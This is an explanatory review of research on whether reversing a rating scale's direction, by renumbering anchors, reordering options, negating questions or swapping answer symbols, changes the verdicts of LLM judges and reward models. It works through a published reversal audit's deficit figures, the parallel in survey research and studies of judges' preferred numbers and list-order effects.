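# Does the direction of a rating scale change what AI judges and reward models decide?

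## How AI judges give verdicts, and four ways to reverse a scale

An AI judge is a language model that receives a text and instructions and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a label or a choice. Developers use judges to compare chatbots because human raters are expensive and a judge will apply whatever criterion the developer writes down. Many also use the scores to train other models, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) points out.

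The meaning of each verdict depends on the polarity of the scale or question, which is the convention that sets whether a high number means good or bad, or whether "yes" means that a text passes or fails. Polarity carries no information about the text, so reversing it should not change the underlying judgment. Whether it does in practice depends partly on the kind of judge and on what exactly the experimenter reverses.

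### From a reply to a verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether mixing bleach and ammonia makes a stronger bathroom cleaner. The chatbot replies that the mixture gives off a toxic gas, and advises the user to use only one of them and open a window. A developer wants to know how safe this reply is.

A developer can ask a judge for a score. The prompt contains the user's question, the reply, a criterion and a scale. The judge generates some text, and an ordinary program extracts the number. The written criteria and score descriptions make up the rubric, and the description of a single point, such as "5 = fully safe", is an anchor. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt of this kind for RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The prompt instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness and safety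 together, write out its reasoning, and then give a whole number from 1 to 5. Refusing a harmful request counts as good, and refusing a harmless one counts as poor. The prompt indicates the scale's direction twice, in a note that the scale runs from "very poor" to "excellent" and in a rule that reserves 5 for responses with hardly any flaw. Anyone who reverses the scale has to change both, or the instructions will contradict each other.

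A judge can also compare two replies, labeled A and B in the prompt, and name the better one. This format has no number to reverse, but a developer could ask for the worse reply instead. Its known weakness is position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test on 1,120 pairs of answers, each shown in both orders. A consistent judge would pick the same answer in both orders, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed to do so on 25.3% of pairs and the much weaker Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Scoring each reply separately and comparing the two numbers avoids this bias, and Kim and colleagues did this whenever their benchmark called for a choice between two responses.

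A safety classifier returns a label. Some classifiers are general models that are given a question such as "Is this reply safe?", and others are trained specifically on examples of acceptable and forbidden text. Both kinds assign a probability to each label, and the developer sets a threshold. If the classifier gives the bleach reply a 3% chance of being unsafe and the threshold is 50%, the reply goes through. Products differ on whether a high score means safe or harmful.

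Reward models differ most from the other judges, since many of them use no rubric. Developers typically take a language model, replace the final layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of replies to give a higher number to the one people preferred. A second model then learns to write replies that earn high numbers. A reward of 2.7 for the bleach reply has no anchor, so it is meaningful only in comparison with the reward for another reply to the same question. Its polarity comes from the training data and the code around the model, so rewording an instruction cannot reverse it. (If a developer uses a prompted judge as the source of rewards, rubrics and anchors apply again.) Reward models still share weaknesses with prompted judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compares them on one benchmark of judging biases and finds that the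 reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 and the prompted judge Claude 3.7 Sonnet both remain highly susceptible to several.

### Four changes that look alike

"Reversing the scale" can mean any of four edits. The table applies each one to the bleach reply and shows what a judge would output if it considered the reply fully safe and the edit did not affect its judgment.

| Change | Instruction before | Instruction after | Correct output |
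|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the anchors | Rate safety from 1 to 5, where 1 = dangerous and 5 = fully safe. | Rate safety from 1 to 5, where 1 = fully safe and 5 = dangerous. | 5 becomes 1 |
| Listing the options in another order | 1 = dangerous, 2 = risky, 3 = doubtful, 4 = mostly safe, 5 = fully safe | 5 = fully safe, 4 = mostly safe, 3 = doubtful, 2 = risky, 1 = dangerous | 5 stays 5 |
| Negating the question | Is the reply safe? Answer Yes or No. | Is the reply unsafe? Answer Yes or No. | Yes becomes No |
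| Swapping the answer symbols | Is the reply safe? Answer Yes if it is safe, No if it is unsafe. | Is the reply safe? Answer No if it is safe, Yes if it is unsafe. | Yes becomes No |

Kim and colleagues study renumbering. They change "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent" and leave the criteria alone. To compare the two scores, the experimenter remaps the second one to the original scale, which on five points means subtracting it from six. A judge that follows the descriptions gives the bleach reply a 5 and then a 1, which remaps to 5. A judge biased toward the number 5 gives 5 both times. Its second score remaps to 1, so the same reply is rated fully safe the first time and dangerous the second.

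Reordering the list keeps each number with its own description, so the scores don't need remapping. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares rubrics listed in ascending, descending and random order. Xu and colleagues use ten orderings of a five-point rubric, chosen so that each score appears in each position exactly twice. They reason that a judge choosing from a list of score descriptions is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and may favour the first or last option as it might favour the first of two replies.

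These two edits are harder to separate than the table suggests, because renumbering the full five-line rubric also changes the order of either the numbers or the descriptions. If the numbers still run from 1 to 5 down the page, "fully safe" moves from the bottom of the list to the top. If the descriptions stay where they were, the numbers run from 5 to 1. For their BiGGen-Bench test, in which every item has its own rubric, Kim and colleagues move the descriptions and keep the scores. In a list that runs from 1 to 5, this puts the best description first. A disagreement between results from the original and renumbered rubrics could therefore be partly due to order, and measuring how much requires another run with the original anchors in reverse order.

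Negating the question reverses the scale by changing what "yes" and "no" answer, while the words themselves keep their usual meanings. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this by asking "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" instead of "Is the proposed answer correct?" A rubric item can be negated in the same way, by changing "the reply avoids dangerous advice" to "the reply contains dangerous advice". *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats judges' sensitivity to such wording as a framing bias, named after the framing effect in psychology.

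Swapping the symbols also produces a "No" for the bleach reply. The question stays the same, but the judge must answer "No" where it would ordinarily answer "Yes". Jang and colleagues include prompts in which "No", "False" or 0 means correct. Using 0 this way is a borderline case, since swapping the symbols on a two-point scale is the same as renumbering it. Using different symbols does not by itself reverse a scale. A rubric can use letters or Roman numerals for its scores, or A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", without giving any symbol the opposite of its usual meaning.

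Two of these edits can cancel each other out. When asked "Is the reply unsafe? Answer No if it is unsafe, Yes if it is safe", an attentive judge answers "Yes" for the bleach reply, but so does a judge that overlooks both changes. A judge that would fail either reversal alone can therefore pass a test that combines them.

### Same meaning, same verdict

All four tests rest on the principle that if two rubrics mean the same thing, their verdicts should match once the experimenter has remapped them. Kim and colleagues call this semantic faithfulness. They treat the numbers in a rubric as arbitrary labels for the descriptions, so a judge that reacts to the numbers is not simply applying the rubric. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) argues that when equivalent prompts produce different verdicts, "the judge" is the model and the prompt together, and a result obtained with one prompt belongs to that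 pair. The paper tries two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, twenty times each. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. This is more an illustration than a measurement, because ten questions are very few and the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions.

The match will never be perfect, because judges do not always give the same verdict when given an identical prompt again. Any test of reversal needs the rate of agreement across identical prompts as its baseline.

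When the two remapped verdicts on a reply differ, at least one of them is wrong, so if they differ on 20% of replies, the error rates of the two directions must average at least 10%. Disagreement alone doesn't show which direction the errors are in. They could all be in the unfamiliar one, in which case they wouldn't affect a developer who only ever uses scales on which 5 is best. But the disagreement does show that something besides the rubric's meaning influences the score. The judge may do well on the ordinary scale partly because the rubric happens to match its habits, so anyone who later adopts a scale on which higher numbers mean more harm can't rely on that performance.

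Agreement between the two directions does not make a judge accurate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change when an edit alters that quality. Correcting a typo in the bleach reply should not affect its safety score, but deleting the warning about toxic gas should lower it. A judge can meet either condition without meeting the other. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. The judges were set to keep the same verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. They did so on 94.5% of them, but changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

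That experiment varies the text and keeps the criterion fixed, while a reversal test keeps the text fixed and varies the criterion, so its figures don't directly measure the effect of scale direction. The warning still applies. A judge that gives every reply a 5 passes any test of list order but fails when the scale is reversed. One that gives every reply a 3 passes both tests, because a 3 on a five-point scale is still a 3 after reversal. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore checks consistency across prompts first, and compares only the judges that pass with human ratings. A judge can also be consistent in one way but not in another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that judges with high agreement on repeated runs often have severe position bias.

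### The same question in survey research

Survey researchers met these problems long before there were language models. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which is called acquiescence. In 1932 the psychologist Rensis Likert, for whom the agree–disagree scale is named, suggested that half the statements in a questionnaire should refer to the opposite pole, so that a person who agreed with everything would stand out. Elek, Cígler and colleagues trace the history of this practice in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* and find no consensus on whether it is worthwhile. Respondents overlook the negation, or work out the right answer and then tick the wrong end of the scale. *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items* (2008) reports that, across four experiments and a set of published data, respondents answered a statement and its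 reversal on the same side of the midpoint about 20% of the time. Weijters and Baumgartner, in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, still recommend reversed items, with caution, because they also cover more of the quality being measured.

In this literature, a "scale direction effect" usually concerns the order of the options, and people do lean slightly towards whichever end comes first. In *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025) gave fifteen questions to about 3,000 members of a Dutch panel. On a range from 0 to 1, answers averaged 0.567 when the high or positive end came first and 0.551 when the low end did, a gap of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Respondents may be choosing the first acceptable option to save effort, or starting from the first option and adjusting too little, but the experiment could not distinguish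 between these explanations. The numbers on the options seem to matter more than their order. In *Does Response Scale Format Affect the Answering of Personality Scales?*, people completed a short personality test on an eight-point scale, and again about three weeks later with the positive end first. Those for whom the positive end was still numbered 8 answered as before, but those for whom it was now 1 gave significantly different answers on every analysis, which suggests that people, too, expect high numbers to stand for good things.

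The closest human counterpart to an AI judge is a person who rates texts. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) uses twelve studies to examine how the polarity of a question affects ratings of readability. Rating differences between opposite wordings are not always mistakes. Elek and colleagues give the example of a person of average height, who can truthfully disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". Similarly, a judge can answer "No" when asked whether a doubtful reply is "safe" and whether it is "dangerous" without contradicting itself. Only exact complements, such as "safe" and "not safe", give a fair test of negation.

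## Reversing the numbers on the scale

A judge that follows its rubric should give the same verdict whether 5 is the best score or the worst. Kim and colleagues tested this on seven judges and five benchmarks, and all seven changed more scores than ordinary inconsistency between runs would explain. The effect ranges from slight to very large. Some of the published figures are based on far fewer responses than others.

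### Three passes over the same responses

Four of the judges are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B. The other three, gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4, are proprietary OpenAI models that the researchers queried through an API.

The benchmarks supply existing responses from other systems, along with human ratings or known correct answers. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, which the judge rates for coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. BiGGen-Bench has 2,780 responses, MT-Bench has 960 answers from multi-turn conversations, and JudgeBench has 620 pairs in which exactly one response is correct. Kim and colleagues took 800 pairs from RewardBench. They used a ten-point scale on MT-Bench and a five-point scale everywhere else.

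Each judge scored the responses three times: with the normal rubric, the reversed rubric, and the normal rubric again. Each time, the judge had to write out its reasoning before giving a number, so it could work out in writing which way the scale ran. Kim and colleagues report that the prompts were identical to the character apart from the score scale. This matters because the normal BiGGen-Bench prompt describes its model answer as a "Score 5" example, and a 5 left in the reversed version would pull the judge toward the wrong end.

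The scores from the reversed pass then need remapping:

remapped score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

On the ten-point scale this means subtracting from 11, so that a 2 becomes a 9. Flip agreement is the share of responses whose remapped score exactly equals the score from the first normal pass. Repeat agreement is the share that received the same score in both normal passes. The audit's main measure is the difference between them:

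reversal deficit = repeat agreement − flip agreement

Exact match is a strict test because it counts a move from 4 to 3 as much as a move from 5 to 1. A longer scale also offers more ways to miss, so Kim and colleagues compare deficits only within a benchmark. One advantage of the ten-point scale is that it has no midpoint, so no whole number from 1 to 10 remaps to itself. A judge that overlooked the reversal would give the same number twice, and its flip agreement would be close to zero. But gpt-4o-mini, which has the largest deficit on three of the other benchmarks, matched its first score on half of the MT-Bench answers, so even a badly affected judge follows the new numbering much of the time.

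### Subtracting the judge's own noise

Kim and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. The model then always picks the most probable word, but repeated runs often still differ. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that their two reasoning judges were not deterministic at temperature 0. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models score 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times each at temperature 0. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude 4.6 Opus reached 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

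The judges in the reversal audit vary even more. *Reliability without Validity* cites earlier studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, and as few as 70% at temperature 1. In the audit, repeat agreement ranges from 0.977 for Gemma-4-31B on SummEval to 0.643 for Qwen3.5-27B on MT-Bench. The ten-point scale probably explains part of the low figure, because a judge that gives a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next fails an exact match.

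On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 have similar flip agreement (0.808 and 0.819, the two highest values on the benchmark), but reversing the scale affects Gemma more once noise is taken into account. When the prompt is unchanged, Gemma repeats its score 97.7% of the time and gpt-5.4 only 86.2%. The deficit, which is the repeat rate minus the flip agreement, is therefore 0.169 for Gemma and 0.042 for gpt-5.4 (calculated before rounding).

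On SummEval, Gemma is the second most robust of the seven judges by flip agreement but only the sixth by deficit. The two rankings differ even more on MT-Bench, where Gemma has both the highest flip agreement (0.623) and the largest deficit (0.333).

Kim and colleagues present the subtraction as a fair way to compare judges that differ in consistency. It is fairer than raw agreement, but it favors noisy judges. Suppose that reversing the scale lowers every remapped score by one point. A judge that always gave a reply a 4 would now always give it a 3, a deficit of 1.00. A judge equally likely to give a 4 or a 3 would now be equally likely to give a 3 or a 2. Its repeat agreement would be 0.50 and its flip agreement 0.25, so the same one-point shift would produce a deficit of only 0.25. The fourfold gap between Gemma and gpt-5.4 may therefore overstate the real difference somewhat. Raw agreement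 is still useful to a developer who runs a judge only once, because a score changed by noise is no more dependable than one changed by the scale.

A judge that gives similar scores when it repeats a rating is not necessarily accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that judges were "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction".

### How large the deficits are

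| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
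| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| Range | 0.027–0.249 | 0.008–0.242 | 0.067–0.333 | 0.000–0.161 | 0.017–0.222 |

The deficit is positive in 34 of the 35 settings and zero in the other, gpt-5.4 on JudgeBench. It exceeds 0.02 in 30 settings, a level Kim and colleagues treat as a rough threshold for practical importance. They measure statistical uncertainty separately, by recomputing each deficit on 2,000 random resamples of the articles, tasks or response pairs. The resulting 95% interval is entirely above zero in 25 of those 30 settings.

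The size of the deficit depends heavily on which model a developer picks. Gemma-4-31B has the largest deficit of the open-weight judges on every benchmark, and on SummEval its deficit is six times that of Qwen3.5-27B, a model of similar size.

A larger model from the same family doesn't reliably help. Qwen3.5-122B does worse than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks, though only by 0.011 to 0.030. This is also a weak test of size, because only about 10 billion of the larger model's 122 billion parameters are active for any one word, as its full name, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, indicates. By that measure, it is the smaller of the two.

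*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tested more model families by changing the scale's range instead of its direction. Each judge scored answers from 0 to 5 and then from 0.74 to 1.48. The researchers converted both sets of scores to a scale of 0 to 100 and counted how many scores moved by more than 10 points. In the GPT-OSS family, that share fell from 51.1% for the 20-billion-parameter model to 16.7% for the 120-billion one. In the Gemma-3 family it fell from 88.0% at 4 billion parameters to 51.6% at 27 billion, but in Qwen3 it rose from 15.7% at 8 billion to 21.0% at 32 billion. Larger judges are therefore usually steadier when the range changes. Qwen looks like the exception in both studies, though neither paper explains why.

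### The API judges' small samples

The four open-weight judges scored the full benchmarks, but the API judges scored much less. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues give a sample size for one API check. In that check, gpt-4o-mini produced 1,413 scores for SummEval summaries of 30 articles. The full benchmark has 1,600 summaries and three criteria, so it would yield 4,800 scores.

The agreement rates indicate roughly how small the other samples are. On JudgeBench and RewardBench, the rates for gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4 are all multiples of 1/60 (0.733 is 44/60 and 0.817 is 49/60), which suggests about 60 responses, or 30 pairs, on each benchmark. The open-weight judges scored 620 pairs on JudgeBench and 800 on RewardBench. On BiGGen-Bench, the rates for all three API judges are multiples of 1/120, which suggests about 120 responses out of 2,780.

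The published intervals are consistent with this inference. Kim and colleagues measured how much averaging the two directions changes accuracy on JudgeBench, and their interval for gpt-5.4 was 4.6 times as wide as their interval for Qwen3.5-122B. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample about one-twentieth as large would produce this difference.

If the inference is right, a deficit of 0.017 on JudgeBench or RewardBench amounts to a single response, as does gpt-5-mini's deficit of 0.008 on BiGGen-Bench. The zero for gpt-5.4 on JudgeBench is then very weak evidence that the model is immune, because changing a handful of responses could have produced a sizeable deficit. On RewardBench, gpt-5-mini has a larger deficit (0.117) than gpt-4o-mini (0.067), although it is much steadier than gpt-4o-mini on the other four benchmarks. The gap comes to about three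 responses, too few to support any conclusion.

The audit's main finding holds without the small samples. The deficit is positive in all 20 settings with open-weight judges and exceeds 0.02 in 19 of them. The most reliable API result is for gpt-4o-mini on SummEval, where the deficit in the appendix check is 25.19 percentage points, with an interval from 21.26 to 29.21.

### Repeating the reversed prompt

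The deficit uses noise measured only on the normal scale, so it could arise even if the judge tends to reach the same verdicts on both scales but is less consistent on the unfamiliar, reversed one.

A judge might rate a reply 4 on every run with the normal scale but, with the reversed scale, give the equivalent of a 4 on 80% of runs and a 3 on the other 20%. Repeat agreement is then 1.00 and flip agreement is 0.80. The deficit of 0.20 looks serious even though the judge's usual verdict has not changed. To allow for this, an experimenter can also run the reversed prompt twice and use the average of the two repeat rates as the baseline. Two reversed runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the baseline becomes (1.00 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.84 and the deficit shrinks to 0.04.

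The two-sided version has a convenient mathematical property. Let p be the probability that the judge gives a reply a particular score on the normal scale, and q the probability that it gives the equivalent score on the reversed one. If runs are independent, the two-sided deficit for that reply equals

½ × the sum of (p − q)² over all scores

This is zero only when both scales produce the same spread of scores, and it can't be negative except through sampling error. The one-sided deficit, however, can be negative even without sampling error. If the judge in the example were steady on the reversed scale and wavered on the normal one, its one-sided deficit would be 0.68 − 0.80 = −0.12, and a real difference between the scales would look like an improvement.

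Kim and colleagues ran this check for gpt-4o-mini on SummEval. The judge's scores matched 90.23% of the time between runs of the normal prompt, 86.62% between runs of the reversed prompt, and only 65.04% across the two directions. Agreement across directions is therefore 25.19 points below the normal prompt's repeat rate. The judge is slightly less consistent on the reversed scale, but averaging the two repeat rates only reduces the gap to 23.39 points, so extra noise explains very little of the effect in this judge.

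A drop in repeat agreement on the reversed scale could explain a larger share of the deficit where the deficit is small. Qwen3.5-27B has a deficit of 2.7 points on SummEval. If its repeat agreement also fell by 3.6 points, the two-sided baseline would remove 1.8 of those 2.7 points. Kim and colleagues recorded a second reversed pass for all four open-weight judges to study averaging, so they could extend the check to these cases. Until someone does, the smallest deficits are best read as upper estimates of a real change in verdict.

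### Criteria with and without a source to check

Two of the benchmarks break down their results by what the judge is assessing. On SummEval, six of the seven judges have their smallest deficit on consistency (whether the summary's claims match the source document) and their largest on coherence or relevance. Similarly, the least affected capability on BiGGen-Bench is grounding, which involves a comparable check and has an average deficit of 0.040. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend, is among the three most affected capabilities for six of the seven judges.

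One judge on each benchmark is an exception to the pattern. On SummEval it is gpt-5.4, whose largest deficit, 0.087, is on consistency. On BiGGen-Bench it is gpt-5-mini, with a deficit of −0.083 on theory of mind, but this is weak evidence because a single reply in a group of twelve would produce a difference of that size.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge is steadier when it can check a response against something external than when it has to construct its own standard. JudgeBench fits this explanation, since it has the smallest deficits overall and its prompt requires the judge to solve the problem first and then check whether the response reaches the right answer. The experiments with numerical ranges in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* are also consistent with it. Averaged over twelve alternative ranges, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgment,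 compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. The two groups overlap, however. Scores moved that much less often on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests (9.9%), than on the AIME mathematics problems (14.6%).

Safety fits this pattern less well, since it is the second most affected capability on BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria are comparatively explicit. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) found something similar in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, when they varied the format, length and sign of rating scales. Depending on which of these they changed, 29% to 40% of online comments moved to a different category of toxicity (low, middle or high). Only 8% to 10% of film reviews changed category when rated for sentiment. This is only a parallel, because they did not reverse the scales and their figures include the models' ordinary noise.

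In the same study, Jo and colleagues gave the models detailed rubrics that broke each quality into parts, which made almost no difference to how much the scores depended on the scale. Judges may therefore be steadier on consistency and grounding because they have a source document, rather than because the criteria are explicit. That could explain the safety result, since a safety judge can have clear rules but no document to compare the reply with. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain, for one, why reasoning tasks on BiGGen-Bench are fairly robust despite being open-ended. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the cause would require rewriting the rubrics while keeping the tasks the same.

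### Effects on rankings

Developers often care more about how systems rank than about individual scores. Averaging over many responses can preserve the ranking even when individual scores change. To measure this, Kim and colleagues compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

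On BiGGen-Bench, five of the seven judges ranked the systems identically in both directions. The other two each changed their winner. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, had a correlation of 0.667 between its two rankings, which with four systems means that one pair changed places, so that pair must have been the top two. A developer using this judge would have chosen a different best system after renumbering the scale. Here the result comes from the full benchmark.

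For gpt-4o-mini the correlation was only 0.286. Noise explains part of the change, since rankings from two runs of the normal prompt correlated at about 0.77, but the reversal clearly had a larger effect. The exact figure may be unreliable. Kim and colleagues say the benchmark has four systems, but four systems form only six pairs, which can't produce a correlation of 0.286, even with ties. The ranking must therefore include more than four systems. If it uses about 120 responses, each system has fewer than 30 on average, so systems with similar scores could easily swap ranks.

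On SummEval, reversing the scale changed most judges' rankings about as much as repeating the normal prompt did. All seven judges changed their rankings when the scale was reversed, with correlations between 0.820 and 0.963, but these figures can be misleading without the repeated runs as a baseline. For gpt-5.4, the correlation between two normal runs (0.821) is lower than the correlation between the two directions (0.837). The effect is again clearest in gpt-4o-mini, where the correlation is about 0.905 between normal runs and 0.820 between directions.

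The ranking deficit is the correlation between repeats minus the correlation between directions. It reaches its maximum of 2.000 in two settings, gpt-4o-mini on JudgeBench and gpt-oss-120B on RewardBench, where the correlation falls from 1 to −1. However, all the other values on these two benchmarks are zero, which suggests that each ranking has only two entries, so a single swap would be enough to produce the maximum.

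Individual scores can change a lot without changing how systems rank. Gemma-4-31B has the audit's largest deficit on MT-Bench, but its ranking deficit there is zero. This happens when a change in the scale affects all the systems in much the same way. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, the 0.74-to-1.48 range lowered average scores on Arena-Hard by 9.8 points out of 100, but the order of the eight systems stayed the same. A developer comparing systems whose scores are far apart may therefore never notice that the judge's scores depend on the scale. But if a developer discards every reply that scores below 4, a change in the scale can affect which replies are kept, because each decision depends on a single score.

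### Which direction is right

A deficit doesn't show which of the two scores is better. Deciding that takes an outside standard, such as human ratings or known answers.

For the open-weight judges, Kim and colleagues' audit compares the average of one normal and one reversed score with the average of two normal scores, and separately with the average of two reversed scores. Subtracting one result from the other shows how averaging two reversed scores performs against averaging two normal ones.

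AI judges are sometimes more accurate with the reversed scale, so a developer who keeps the normal one may be using the less accurate direction. On RewardBench, Gemma-4-31B agrees with the benchmark's labels 2.65 percentage points more often with the reversed scale than with the normal one, and gpt-oss-120B agrees 2.19 points more often. Qwen3.5-122B agrees 0.65 points more often with the normal scale. On SummEval, Gemma's correlation with human ratings is also slightly higher with the normal scale, by 0.0075.

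These differences are mostly small, and Kim and colleagues publish no confidence intervals for them. Ties also complicate the comparison, because a judge gets half credit when it gives both responses in a pair the same score. A scale that leads the judge to spread its scores more widely could therefore raise its accuracy without making it follow the rubric any better.

The deficit also doesn't show what moved the scores. The obvious explanation is that a judge leans toward 4 or 5 regardless of what the label beside the number means, but on BiGGen-Bench the order of the descriptions could also explain the shift.

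## Preferred numbers, anchoring and the order of options

Researchers have measured a judge's preference for certain numbers separately from its preference for certain positions in the list. They have also measured how much a score already in the prompt influences the judge. Their main experiments don't change what the numbers mean, so they can show how strong each influence is but not how much of a reversal deficit it explains.

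### Favorite numbers

Language models are bad at picking random numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, use this weakness to estimate which scores a judge favors before it is given anything to grade. They had ChatGPT write 100 paraphrases of a request for a random whole number within the range of the scale, and kept the ten with the least surprising wording. They then recorded the probability the judge assigned to each number and averaged it over the ten prompts.

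The correction makes favored numbers less likely when the judge scores a real text. Let p(y) be the judge's probability for score y on that text, and r(y) its probability for the same number in the random-number test. The corrected probability is proportional to

p(y) ÷ r(y)^λ

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The researchers chose it for each task, from 0.1 to 1, using a set of human scores. (Their own formula adds a term to the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, which comes to the same thing.)

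Suppose a judge gives a reply a 10% chance of a 3, a 50% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. In the random-number test, it chose 3 and 4 20% of the time each, and 5 40% of the time. With λ = 1, dividing the reply's probabilities by those from the test gives 0.5, 2.5 and 1.0, which rescale to 12.5%, 62.5% and 25%. The final score is the probability-weighted average, which drops from 4.30 to about 4.13.

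The five judges were small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and they favored different scores. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B favored the highest score, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B often favored 1, and Gemma-2-9B favored both ends. These preferences also changed with the range of the scale, and considerably when the researchers put the grading instructions before the request, so a developer who reversed a rubric would have to measure the judge's preferences again. A reversal test would also fail to detect a lean like Gemma's if it were equally strong at both ends, because reversing the scale swaps 1 and 5.

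The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | No correction | Preferences from the bare request | Preferences with task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 |
| Helpfulness of responses | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 |

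The largest gain, on sentence similarity, comes mostly from one model. Llama rose from 0.075 to 0.470, while the average of the other four judges rose only from 0.755 to 0.776. An older method, which estimates the judge's number preferences by giving it an empty input such as "N/A", did better on relatedness (0.628) and helpfulness (0.156).

The correction did little on helpfulness because it made the wrong score more likely. Human raters gave the top score of 4 most often, while every judge except Prometheus gave most responses a 3. The judges had shown little preference for 3 in the random-number test, so the correction made that score even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the correction's small effect to the models' limited ability. It is also possible that the judges gave so many 3s because they avoided the label "extremely helpful", not because they preferred the number.

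When the scale is reversed, a judge that favors the description "good" switches to the number that now means "good", so its leniency or severity causes no deficit. A judge that favors the number 4 itself does show a deficit, because it still tends to choose 4 after the meaning of 4 has changed.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* provides some evidence that much of what looks like number preference is leniency. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses, and Mistral-Small gave more 4s than human raters did. When the researchers replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, the overall pattern of scores hardly changed, except in the small Qwen3-8B. A preference for the digit itself should have weakened after the replacement. The test isn't conclusive, because "B" and "iv" have the same rank as 4.

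Judges can also read a meaning into numbers that the rubric does not intend. When Jo and colleagues changed one feature of a scale, scores moved by about a tenth of the scale's length on average, and toxicity ratings were especially sensitive to whether the scale included negative numbers. They cite a survey experiment in which people used the lower half of a scale less when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. Respondents took a negative number to mean the opposite of the quality rather than its absence. More reasoning reduced this sensitivity in the open models. The judges in the reversal audit, which reasoned before scoring, may therefore depend less on such associations than Asato's judges, which answered immediately.

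### First and last in the list

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 28.6% of the BiGGen-Bench scores from Qwen3-32B and 46.2% of those from Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o was more stable, and often fewer than 25% of its scores changed. These rates include scores that would have changed if the same prompt had simply been run again.

The changed scores matched human ratings slightly better, although the researchers call them corrupted. For Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation on BiGGen-Bench rose from 0.509 to 0.522. Across five judges and two benchmarks with human ratings, the descending list raised the correlation in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.032, while a random order lowered it in seven.

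These figures are relevant to the reversal audit because Kim and colleagues' renumbered BiGGen-Bench rubric also puts the best description first. Qwen3.5-27B changed 18.8% of its scores after that edit. Reordering alone changed a larger share of Qwen3-32B's scores, though the comparison is loose because Qwen3-32B is an older model.

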